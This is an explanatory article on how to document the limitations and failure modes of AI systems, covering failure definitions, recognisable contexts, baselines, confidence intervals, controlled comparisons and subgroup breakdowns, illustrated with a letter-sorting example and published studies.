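# Documenting the Limitations and Failure Modes of AI Systems

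## What failures, contexts and baselines are

Documenting the limitations and failure modes of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding the conditions under which it goes wrong, measuring how badly, and telling the people who might rely on it. Developers do much of this work and publish the results in model cards and system cards, documents that describe a system and its tests. Outside researchers, auditors and government institutes also do some of it. The methods come from reliability engineering, statistics, security testing and machine learning. These fields use many of the same words in different ways, so the basic terms need careful definition.

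### Failures, failure modes and limitations

A failure is an output or action that falls short of a standard stated before the test. A tester who decides which outputs are bad only after reading them can arrive at almost any failure count. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers aircraft, cars and robots, for which engineers can write the standard as a formal specification and count any violation as a failure. One of its examples requires that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment, so testers can tell without dispute whether a simulated flight broke the rule.

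Failure is harder to define for text. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) adopts an older definition, in which a failure occurs when the delivered service departs from the correct one, and extends it to AI services that produce semantically incorrect text. The extension works only if someone has defined correct text. For a summary, the standard might be that it makes no claim that is missing from the original.

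Engineers also separate a failure from its cause. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows an international software engineering vocabulary in which an error is a mistaken human action or a wrong internal state, a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software, and a failure is the system's inability to perform a required function within specified limits. Khlaaf warns that standards and fields use these words inconsistently, and "failure mode" is one example. Khlaaf lists it as the form a failure takes. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), following the reliability scholar Rausand, defines a failure as an event, a fault as the state that follows, and a failure mode as a description of how the fault appears.

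For machine-learning systems, only the descriptive part of these definitions is worth keeping, because a model that misreads handwriting usually has no broken component and is running as its developers built it. A failure mode is therefore best understood as a recurring way of failing, described so that others can recognise it. For example, one misfiled letter is a failure, and the failure mode behind it might be "files a letter by a word that the writer has crossed out".

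A limitation is broader than a single failure. It is a task or set of conditions in which a system fails often enough that users should rely on it less, or not at all. Developers often list gaps in testing under the same heading, but a gap in testing is missing evidence rather than a known weakness. "Accuracy drops on handwriting" describes a limitation. If the developer writes "nobody has tested it on letters in Welsh", the system may still do well in Welsh.

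### Contexts that a user can recognise in time

According to Khlaaf, hardware parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software failures are systematic, meaning each has a cause that persists until someone changes the design. If the cause persists, the conditions that trigger the failure are worth describing. A context is a set of such conditions of use that people can recognise before they know the outcome.

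"Handwritten letters" qualifies as a context because a clerk can see the handwriting on opening the envelope and send the letter elsewhere. Nobody can pick out "letters that the classifier got wrong" until the correct answers are known, so that group does not qualify. Reporting that the classifier does badly on this group would also be uninformative, because its accuracy there is zero by definition and any alternative that gets a single letter right will look better.

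*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that learned to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays partly from the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors typically insert during treatment. The models therefore made frequent errors on patients without a drain, including untreated patients for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. "No chest drain" is a usable context because a physician can check for a drain before the model returns a result. But one of the groups the paper defines is "collapsed lungs without chest drains", and membership of that group depends on the diagnosis the physician is trying to make.

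Their formal definition permits this. Machine-learning researchers call a part of the data that shares some property a subgroup or slice, and in *Domino* the function that assigns an example to a slice may use the correct answer as well as the input. *Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) allows the same. That is fine for a developer who wants to know what to repair. A warning to users has to name a condition they can see, but the measurement can still use the correct answer. For example, the warning could give the share of collapsed lungs that the model missed in X-rays without a drain. Plain accuracy over all X-rays without a drain could hide the problem if most of those patients are healthy and the model correctly clears them.

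Developers can also specify contexts in advance. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from automated driving, a description of the operating conditions in which a system is meant to behave properly. Khlaaf criticizes general-purpose models for lacking one, which leaves evaluators with more applications, and so more risks, than they could assess.

### Baselines and a worked example

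A baseline is what a tester compares a system with, such as a simple rule, a smaller model, the previous version, or a person working without the system. The simplest kind is a trivial predictor, which always returns the same answer or applies a fixed rule with no parameters fitted to data. If nine in ten emails are legitimate, a program that labels every email "legitimate" is right 90% of the time, so a spam filter that is right 91% of the time is only slightly more accurate than this baseline.

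*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives much the same reason for using baselines, which is that they let a reader judge whether 10% on some test is a strong or a poor result. The network, a group of government bodies that evaluate AI, adds that the baseline measurement must itself be statistically robust, and that evaluators should score all outputs with the same criteria and graders.

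Some definitions of failure compare a system's performance in one context with its own performance elsewhere. Rauba and colleagues call it a "model failure" when a model does worse on a subgroup than it does on average, and Eyuboglu and colleagues compare performance inside a slice of the data with performance outside it. Under either definition, a model that scores 95% by day and 85% by night fails at night, even if every available alternative scores 60% there. A model that is equally bad everywhere has no failures of this kind. A user has a reason to switch only if the system does worse than an alternative, which is a separate finding from whether it does worse than its own average.

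In an invented example, an office must sort 10,000 letters by department. Of these, 9,500 are typed and 500 are handwritten. The office tries a trained classifier and a keyword rule that, for instance, sends any letter containing "invoice" to accounts.

| Letters sorted correctly | Typed (9,500) | Handwritten (500) | All (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 9,025 (95%) | 300 (60%) | 9,325 (93.25%) |
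| Keyword rule | 8,360 (88%) | 350 (70%) | 8,710 (87.1%) |

The classifier wins by 6.15 percentage points overall but loses by 10 on handwritten letters. These letters make up only a twentieth of the mail, so the loss takes just half a point off the overall lead.

How much handwriting would it take to reverse the overall result? Let *h* be the handwritten share. The classifier's overall accuracy is 0.95(1 − *h*) + 0.60*h*, or 0.95 − 0.35*h*. The rule's is 0.88(1 − *h*) + 0.70*h*, or 0.88 − 0.18*h*. The rule is ahead when

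0.88 − 0.18*h* > 0.95 − 0.35*h*, so 0.17*h* > 0.07, so *h* > 7/17, or about 41%.

At a branch office where 60% of the mail is handwritten, the rule would score 77.2% and the classifier 74%, though nobody has altered either program. (This assumes that each program's accuracy on each kind of letter stays put when the mix changes. It might not, if the branch's correspondents also have worse handwriting.)

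The head office can use both the classifier and the rule. Its clerks can tell typed letters from handwritten ones at a glance, so they can give the typed letters to the classifier and the handwritten ones to the rule. This gets 9,375 letters right, 50 more than the classifier alone. It wouldn't be possible with a "context" that can only be identified from the results.

### What a test score covers

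The test distribution is the mix of cases a test draws from, including how common each kind is. In the letter example, 5% of the cases are handwritten, and the 93.25% figure applies to that mix.

Even with the right mix, a test contains only some of the cases it could have. A confidence interval expresses the resulting uncertainty as a range, computed from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For the classifier's 60% on 500 handwritten letters, the 95% interval is about 56% to 64%. With only 50 letters it would be about 46% to 74%, which includes the rule's 70%. With 500 letters, the interval for the 10-point gap between the two programs excludes zero. Even if their mistakes overlapped as little as possible, it would run from roughly 3 to 17 points.

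How wide the interval should be depends on which accuracy is being estimated. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark (a standard test set) from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Intervals for the larger population are wider because they must allow for the choice of questions. NIST's researchers analysed 22 large language models and found that some pairs may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the larger population.

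A confidence interval cannot correct for a test whose mix of inputs differs from the mix in use. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Kaur argues that a test without a single failure puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the distribution of test inputs to the distribution of inputs in use. The failures could all come from inputs that are very rare in the test but very common in use. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, the collections' prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and under 0.06 with the real queries. Kaur cautions that the real queries represent ordinary use, and that the collections may be much closer to what attackers type.

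Scores of this kind describe the average case, in which each input counts in proportion to how common it is. The worst case is the most harmful behaviour over a stated set of inputs, however rare. Suppose the classifier files a report of a gas leak under general enquiries. That is one of 675 mistakes in the average, but it may be the only one that matters in a worst-case analysis. Red teams, groups of people who deliberately look for a system's weaknesses, are better placed to find the worst case than a fixed test set is, because they can design inputs for the particular system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, also describes this advantage. The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst behaviour a red team finds.

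### Existence, rate and comparison

"The classifier fails on handwriting" can mean that it has misfiled one handwritten letter, that it misfiles 40% of handwritten letters, or that it misfiles more of them than the keyword rule does. Failure reports often switch between these claims, although each needs different evidence.

| Evidence | A failure exists | It happens at a given rate | The system is worse than an alternative |
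|---|---|---|---|
| One reproduced example | Yes | No | No |
| Deliberate search for failures | Yes, if it finds one | Not from the raw count | No |
| Random sample from a stated distribution | Yes, if it contains one | Yes, for that distribution | Only if the alternative faces a comparable sample |
| Controlled comparison on the same inputs | Yes, if one occurs | Yes, for the test distribution | Yes, for the test distribution |
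| Incident records from real use | Yes, after checking | Only with a count of uses and near-complete reporting | Only with matching records for the alternative |
| Formal proof | Can also rule failures out, within its assumptions | Only a rate of zero, if it rules failures out | Not by itself |

One example is enough to show that a failure exists, however biased the search that found it. In what Corso and colleagues call falsification, the tester looks for any disturbance in the environment that makes the system violate its specification. If a model samples its answers at random, the tester should also repeat the input to learn whether the failure recurs. An unsuccessful search proves little by comparison, since the tester may have looked in the wrong places.

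A rate needs a denominator. Corso and colleagues define the probability of failure as an expected value,

P(fail) = E[ 1{ *f*(*x*) violates the specification } ],

where *x* is a disturbance drawn from a model of the real environment, *f*(*x*) is the resulting course of events, and the bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the share of failures when disturbances turn up as often as they do in reality. A pile of failures from a deliberate search cannot supply that number, because the searcher chose the inputs for their tendency to fail. Such a search may not even show the variety of failures. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to settle on a single failure, such as the likeliest or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. (Very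 rare failures call for special estimation methods, since an ordinary sample may contain none.)

Checking rates for many subgroups also risks false alarms. Rauba and colleagues point out that each subgroup a tester examines is another statistical test. At the usual 5% threshold, a tester who checks 100 subgroups should expect about five false alarms even if the model is equally good on all of them. Stricter thresholds remove most of these but also miss some real weaknesses.

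Comparing two rates usually takes more data than bounding one. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, then by Kaur's calculation, 299 independent prompts bring the chance of seeing no harmful answer below 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved the rate, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each version.

Getting a large enough sample is also easier than making sure a comparison is valid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the analogy of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The statement is indisputable as a description of those patients. Extending it to future patients is an inference, which needs a statistical test. Calling the new treatment superior is an evaluation, which also involves side effects and perhaps cost.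 If the researchers had compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, the comparison would have been invalid however many patients they studied.

On handwriting, the keyword rule sorted 50 more of the 500 letters correctly than the other program did, and the interval suggests that it would also do better on similar letters in future. Whether the office should prefer it for handwriting depends on which letters each program misfiles, because losing one complaint may do more harm than losing a dozen thank-you notes.

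## Controlled comparisons with a simpler baseline

When a tester runs a system and a baseline on the same inputs, what the comparison shows depends on the baseline. A simple statistical rule shows whether a complex model earns its cost, and the previous version shows whether users should accept an update. For a tool that assists people, the natural baseline is similar people working without it. (Some fields have a strong alternative of their own, such as the physics-based models that weather services already run.)

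### Simple predictors

Researchers who propose a new deep learning model, a neural network with many layers, usually report that it beats existing methods. This result means little if they chose weak methods for comparison or tuned them badly. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the published improvement a simple method could recover on 36 prediction tasks. The tasks came from papers published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each paper proposed a deep learning method, for instance to predict how tightly a drug binds to a protein.

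For each task, the researchers gave the training data to an agent running Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, and asked it for "a reasonable baseline model". The agent could write and run one script, which had 30 minutes on four processor cores and no access to a graphics card, the internet or pretrained models. The researchers ran five independent attempts per task and used the median score of the attempts that produced predictions.

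Since the tasks use different measures, they converted every result into a ratio called simple baseline strength:

*S* = (*b* − *t*) / (*d* − *t*)

Here *b* is the score of the agent's baseline, *t* is the score of a trivial predictor, and *d* is the published score of the deep model. A trivial predictor might, for example, always return the average of the training data. A baseline that does no better than the trivial predictor gets 0, and one that matches the published model gets 1. The formula also works for error measures, where lower is better, because the top and bottom change sign together.

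Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%. The baseline matched or beat the published model on 12 tasks and recovered less than half of the improvement on six. In all six, the agent worked from raw sequences, text descriptions of structures or atomic coordinates instead of a table of features. But the baseline came close to the published model on several other tasks with the same kinds of input, so input type alone does not predict where deep learning is worth using.

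A baseline with a strength of 95% can be almost as accurate as the published model or have twice its error. On a task about how well organic compounds dissolve, the trivial predictor's error is 1.10 and the published model's is 0.95. A baseline with a strength of 95% would have an error of about 0.96, a difference from the published model that hardly anyone would notice. On a task about the energies of metal clusters, the trivial predictor's error is 913 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom and the published model's is 41. A strength of 95% then means an error of about 85, twice that of the published model. Strength also doesn't show whether both models are poor. For one task on the speed of enzymes, the published model accounts for only about 21% of the variation, so a baseline that equals it is also of little use to a biochemist. Ellington and colleagues warn that equal differences in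 strength need not be equally useful.

"Simple" needs some qualification, because the prompt did not specify a simple model. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and 85 used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the trees before them. The results are better evidence that a quick, low-compute model gets close to the published models than that an elementary formula does.

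Several features of the design make individual results less certain:

- Of 180 attempts, 23 crashed before making predictions, and the task medians leave them out. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median where it was.
- The documentation that the agent read gave the published score in at least 23 of the 36 tasks. The test answers were out of its reach, and an audit found no script in the main experiment that used the published score. The language model may still have met the papers or datasets during its own training.
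- The researchers rebuilt each task from public data and code, sometimes imperfectly. They used one split into training and test data, and for 13 tasks they compared it with a single published figure for an evaluation over several splits.
- They did not rerun the deep models. A published score can reflect far more tuning than the agent had time for, and in one case the reference was the best of 488 configurations.

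Some of these problems favour the agent and others favour the published models. Repeated attempts at the same task also typically span a range of 0.10, so a strength of 0.97 is hard to tell from one of 1.03. This makes the count of 12 tasks fairly uncertain. The finding that a simpler model usually recovers most of the improvement is much more reliable, because the median barely depends on how crashes are handled.

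Ellington and colleagues list similar earlier cases, in which one-layer linear models outperformed elaborate forecasting networks on nine datasets, and simple rules could often outperform six of the seven neural recommendation systems that researchers managed to reproduce. All of these results compare overall scores, so they show that a model's advantage may be small or absent, but not under which conditions it does worse.

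### Comparisons that rerun both sides

Biologists have had a similar argument about foundation models, which learn general patterns from a large collection of data and then serve as the starting point for many tasks. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models on predicting how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers alter particular genes. None outperformed the simple baselines. One baseline predicts the effect of two alterations together by just adding their separate effects.

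*Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026) compares methods for identifying a cell's type from its gene activity. Souza and Mehta reran every foundation model on the same data splits as their own methods, so differences in test data could not explain the differences in scores, as they can in comparisons with published scores.

Their simplest method, scTOP, has no parameters to tune. It ranks the genes within each cell by activity, averages the labelled cells of each type to build a reference profile, and assigns each new cell the type whose profile fits best, after allowing for the similarity between profiles. They tested the methods on testis cells from eight mammal species, using labels from one species to identify cell types in another. They scored the results with macro F1, which combines misses and false alarms for each cell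 type and then averages over types, so rare types count as much as common ones. scTOP scored 0.679, compared with 0.639 for Geneformer, the best foundation model, and 0.515 for a version of TranscriptFormer, a model trained on more than 100 million cells.

The order reversed on human cells from 26 tissues, where TranscriptFormer scored 0.911 and the simple approach scored 0.887. scTOP's plain matching had not been enough for these noisier data, so Souza and Mehta kept its ranking step and added gene selection, data compression, and a standard statistical classifier. The claim in their title therefore holds for the cross-species test but not for the human tissues.

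Souza and Mehta also put more effort into their own pipeline than into the foundation models. They adapted the pipeline to each task. To detect cells infected with the virus that causes COVID-19, for example, they grouped similar cells and trained a separate classifier for each group. They put the same standard classifier on top of every foundation model and did not train any of those models further on the task (fine-tuning). A team that tailored the foundation models just as carefully might get different results.

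Shrivastava (2026), in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, addressed this problem by fixing the tuning budget in advance. The study tested software that generates synthetic tables, which a hospital might share in place of real patient records. Before the main runs, Shrivastava preregistered the study, publishing the hypothesis, measures and analyses so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results. The study compared three deep generators with four simple ones on eight public datasets, cut down to between 200 and 20,000 rows. The strongest simple generators were two variants of SMOTE, which creates new rows by interpolating between similar real ones. Each method with settings to tune got about 20 tuning trials, followed by five runs with different random seeds.

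Shrivastava scored each generator by training classifiers on its synthetic rows and testing them on real ones. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and random guessing scores 0.5. In 23 of the 24 pairings of three deep generators with eight datasets, the deep generator did not beat the best simple one at any size by more than the variation between seeds. The best simple generator beat all three deep ones in 40 of 49 combinations of dataset and size.

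The margins were small, though. The simple generator's lead exceeded the variation between seeds in only 28 of the 49 combinations. Shrivastava concludes that there is "no measurable reason to prefer a deep generator" at small sizes, but does not claim that the simple ones are better. This distinction matters when documenting a limitation. If two methods score about the same but one takes 0.1 seconds to fit and the other 104, most users should pick the faster one, but that doesn't mean the slower one has failed.

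A simple generator came first in 62% of cases at the three smallest sizes and in every case from 2,000 rows upward, although Shrivastava had expected the simple methods' advantage to be largest with the least data. On four other datasets, all medical and small to begin with, deep generators came first twice and tied once. Researchers often imitate a small dataset by cutting down a large one, but in this study the two kinds of dataset led to different conclusions about which method to use.

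Measuring privacy instead of usefulness could also reverse the advice. SMOTE does well because its rows stay close to real ones, but this closeness also leaks information. An attack meant to detect whether a given person's record was in the training data reached an AUROC of 0.740 against SMOTE and 0.530 against TVAE, one of the deep generators. A hospital that wants synthetic data for privacy may do better with TVAE, which came second on usefulness.

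### Conditions under which the lead disappears

In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested six foundation models on 14 predictions, such as death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and the onset of particular diseases. Most of the data came from more than six million patients at Columbia University's medical centre. For comparison, they converted the patient histories into tables of features in two ways and trained two standard types of model on each version. This gave four baselines per task, of which they reported the best.

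On average, the best foundation models won. Among seven entries (the six models and the best baseline), a model called MOTOR had a mean rank of 1.79 for telling patients with and without the outcome apart, and the baseline had 3.57. Only one other foundation model ranked above the baseline on the Columbia data, and only narrowly, at 3.43. Ranks don't show how large the differences are, but Jeanselme and colleagues also broke the comparison down by three conditions that a hospital can check before it adopts a model:

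| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Few labelled patients | The best foundation model beat the best baseline on most tasks. The gap often shrank as labels grew from 100 to 100,000. |
| Rare outcome | For stroke caused by a blocked vessel and for one type of leukaemia, both under 1% of cases, foundation models gained little. |
| Model from another hospital | A model pretrained on Stanford's records did worse at Columbia than the baseline and than the same design pretrained locally. |

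The last result is the most useful warning because it identifies a case where the hospital would do better with the simpler method. Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that the cause is a difference in how the two hospitals keep records. Columbia's data hold an average of 118 distinct events per patient per year, and Stanford's about 29. They tested only one transferred model and one pair of hospitals, so the result shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often. They also trained the foundation models further on the rarer outcomes and others where the models had performed poorly. This didn't reliably close the gap, and for stroke two of the three models did not improve.

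Doing worse on rare outcomes is a limitation of particular pretrained models, so a developer has to test for it each time. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets for predicting which borrowers default, and 27 methods on seven datasets for predicting how much lenders then lose. Two recent foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, and their lead was largest with small samples and with strongly imbalanced data, where defaults are rare. These models work differently from the medical ones. They learn from large numbers of mostly synthetic tables, and then use the labelled examples of a new dataset when making a prediction.

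Some comparisons leave out simple alternatives altogether, by setting a new foundation model only against other foundation models. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, added a conventional network trained from scratch for each brain-scan task. On public datasets, their own model was the only one of four pretrained models to beat it on average. A contest among the four alone would have produced a winner and three runners-up, and readers would not have learned that the runners-up offered no consistent advantage over starting from nothing. (Since the winner is the authors' own model, a test by someone else would be more convincing.)

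### A smaller model as the baseline

For users of language models, the simpler alternative is often a smaller model, which costs less to run. Larger models usually do better, but on some tasks they do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks, identified 11. Some contained a distracting easier task, for instance, and others relied on misleading patterns in the data.

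Most of these reversals did not persist in larger models. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues tried the 11 tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), a wider range of sizes than the contest had covered. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell at first and then recovered in the largest models. This may be because a medium-sized model is capable enough to carry out the distracting task, while a larger one can also tell that it should ignore it. A report that a larger model does worse should therefore state the range of sizes tested, since the trend may reverse just beyond that range.

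Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for reversals among ordinary test questions by running 31 models on 1,485 questions from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the questions, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters were right more often than models with 70 billion or more, by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Hakim suspected that the large models made mistakes because they wrote too much. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 questions to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to be brief, such as a limit of 50 words for mathematics.

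Brevity raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and lowered that of the small models by 3.1. The small models' lead shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. The results varied a good deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions selected | Small models' lead, normal prompt | Small models' lead, brief answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (reading) | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
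| ARC-Easy (science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |

The "reversal" in the title comes from the last two rows, where the large models moved ahead. Those rows cover at most 24 questions in total, and a 7.7-point lead on 13 questions is a difference of one question.

A bigger problem is that Hakim chose the 115 questions because the large models had done worse on them than the small models, and then reported the gaps on those same questions. All 115 gaps therefore favour the small models. This selection also biases the average gap and the statistical tests comparing the two groups on these questions, as happens whenever someone picks the most extreme of many results and treats them as typical.

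A hypothetical case shows how easily chance can add questions to such a list. Suppose six small models each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, six large ones each have a 90% chance, and all of them err independently. Although the large models are better on every question, the small models will give more correct answers on about 17% of questions by luck. Real models tend to get the same questions wrong, which lowers that figure, so the calculation doesn't show that Hakim's 7.7% is only chance, but the count alone can't rule that out.

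The brevity experiment is stronger evidence than the list, because Hakim changed only the prompt and watched accuracy change, but it doesn't settle the matter. Large models' accuracy on questions they happened to fail will tend to rise after almost any change, because it has little room to fall. Repeating the normal prompt on models that had already helped to select the questions wouldn't provide fresh evidence either, because Hakim set the models to give their most probable answer every time. The experiment also did not test brevity on the 715 questions where large models had done better. If short answers hurt there, as they slightly did on BoolQ, a blanket instruction to be brief could lower overall accuracy.

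A better design would pick the questions using some of the models and measure the gap using others. It would be even better to have a description that someone could apply to a new question before knowing the answer, such as "short arithmetic problems with one irrelevant number".

### The previous version as the baseline

An update can raise a system's overall accuracy and still break things that used to work. Suppose the office from the earlier example replaces its classifier, which sorts 9,325 of 10,000 letters correctly, with a new version that sorts 9,500 correctly. These totals would be the same whether the new version corrected 175 old mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected all 675 old mistakes and misfiled 500 letters that the old version got right.

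For the clerks, these are very different updates. They may have learned over months which letters to double-check, and 500 new mistakes would fall among letters they had stopped checking. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2021) calls such cases "negative flips" and measures them as the share of test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A tester needs both versions' answers to every case to calculate this share, so developers who keep only total scores cannot work it out later.

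If a system samples its answers at random, some will change even without an update. Running the old version twice on the same cases shows how many. Only changes beyond that number are evidence about the new version. To write a useful warning, the tester still has to find out what the changed cases have in common and check the pattern on new cases.

The choice of test cases can make a comparison misleading. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime.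 The model's behaviour had changed, but the March version had little ability to lose. A baseline that always answers "prime" would have scored 100%, which shows that the test can't measure the skill.

### People working without the system

A system's accuracy is weak evidence of whether the people it assists are better off with it. A randomised trial tests this directly by choosing at random who uses the system, or for which tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports one such trial, run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task.

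With AI allowed, tasks took 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time. Afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%, so a survey of their opinions would have indicated a speedup instead of a slowdown.

The result describes experts using early-2025 tools on familiar code, and it is now dated. In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

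METR also explained why the new figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial measured its effect only on the rest. As a system becomes more useful and popular, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it for comparison.

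In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work related to producing viruses, which matters for estimating the risk of biological weapons. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or the internet alone. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant.

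In groups of this size, 5.2% and 6.6% correspond to about four people and five people, too small a difference to conclude that novices did worse with AI. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better. If those percentages were the true rates, a trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The data also do not show that the models made no difference. The language-model group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, although that difference was also not statistically significant. To claim that two options are equivalent, researchers have to state beforehand how large a difference would be unimportant, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. The accurate summary of the main result is that the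 trial did not detect a benefit for novices using mid-2025 models.

### Choosing a fair baseline

A comparison is easiest to trust when both sides had the same opportunity to do well. For tuning, this means an equal number of attempts to find good settings, as in Shrivastava's trials. However, Shrivastava did not tune how long the deep generators trained, and admits that some of them may have needed longer. Unequal tuning matters less when it favours the losing side. The winning models in Baesens and colleagues' comparison ran without any tuning for the task, so unequal tuning can't explain why they won.

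Equal data means the same training rows and test cases, and it can matter a great deal. In a side experiment on a smaller set of tasks, Ellington and colleagues gave their agent only a tenth of the training rows. Median baseline strength fell from 0.83 to 0.62, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Full equality is impossible with foundation models because they have already learned from other data. Those data may include the test cases, which is why Ellington and colleagues did not let their agent use pretrained models.

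Information about the task is easier to overlook. One task was to estimate the force of a person's fingers from electrical signals in the muscles. In the main experiment, the agent read instructions to build a separate model for each person and direction of movement, and its baseline had a strength of 1.01. When the researchers withheld the task's documentation, the baseline scored 0.15, even though the agent had the full text of the paper. If a developer gives such information to the new system but gives the baseline only the raw data, the results will show a large improvement that has little to do with the system itself.

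The baseline should also be an option the user could choose in practice. In medicine, that may be a policy such as treating every patient, which can be compared with a model using a measure called net benefit. An academic alternative that no hospital uses is a less informative baseline, however well it performs.

The tester should choose the baseline before seeing the test results. Trying several and reporting only the weakest or only the strongest biases the comparison for or against the system. To avoid this, the tester can select the baseline on separate validation data. When Ellington and colleagues picked the attempt with the best validation score for each task, mean strength was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the median attempt and 0.93 for the attempt with the best test score. Choosing by test score would have added only 0.01 in that case, but readers can't know this unless the tester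 reports all the attempts.

Preregistration lets readers check a paper's results against its predictions. Shrivastava had also predicted that the ranking of the deep generators would be unstable at small sizes, and had specified that the prediction would count as wrong if a measure of agreement between rankings exceeded 0.8. The measured agreement was 0.806, and the paper reports the prediction as false.

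## Breaking an average down by subgroup

An overall score can hide the fact that, on some kinds of input, a simpler baseline beats the system or the system is too inaccurate to use. To find such weaknesses, testers split the test data into subgroups and score each one. They can choose the subgroups in advance or have an algorithm search for weak ones. A search can reveal problems that nobody thought to check for, but it can also turn up weaknesses that exist only in that sample.

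### Subgroups named in advance

Testers often summarise a breakdown by its worst-group accuracy. This is the accuracy on the subgroup where the system does worst, out of a stated list *G*:

worst-group accuracy = min { accuracy on *g* : *g* in *G* }

In the letter-sorting example, the classifier's worst-group accuracy is its 60% on handwriting. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives a real breakdown for a hate speech classifier. The test, HateCheck, has 3,728 comments, most of them about one of seven groups of people.

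| Comments about | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Women | 79.4% |
| Muslims | 78.3% |
| Immigrants | 71.5% |
| Black people | 70.7% |
| Gay people | 70.6% |
| Trans people | 53.3% |
| Disabled people | 47.3% |
| All comments | 69.4% |

The worst-group accuracy is 47.3%, for comments about disabled people. This is 22 points below the average and about as good as random guessing between the two labels, "hateful" and "not hateful". With about 485 comments in this group, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 43% to 52%. For trans people, it is about 49% to 58%. The classifier almost certainly does badly on both groups, but it is not certain which is worse.

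Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on which subgroups the tester lists. If a tester splits one subgroup into two, at least one part will score no higher than the whole did, so a finer list tends to lower the figure for the same model on the same data. Two developers can compare their worst-group accuracies only if they used the same list. A high worst-group accuracy also doesn't show that the model performs well on groups that nobody listed.

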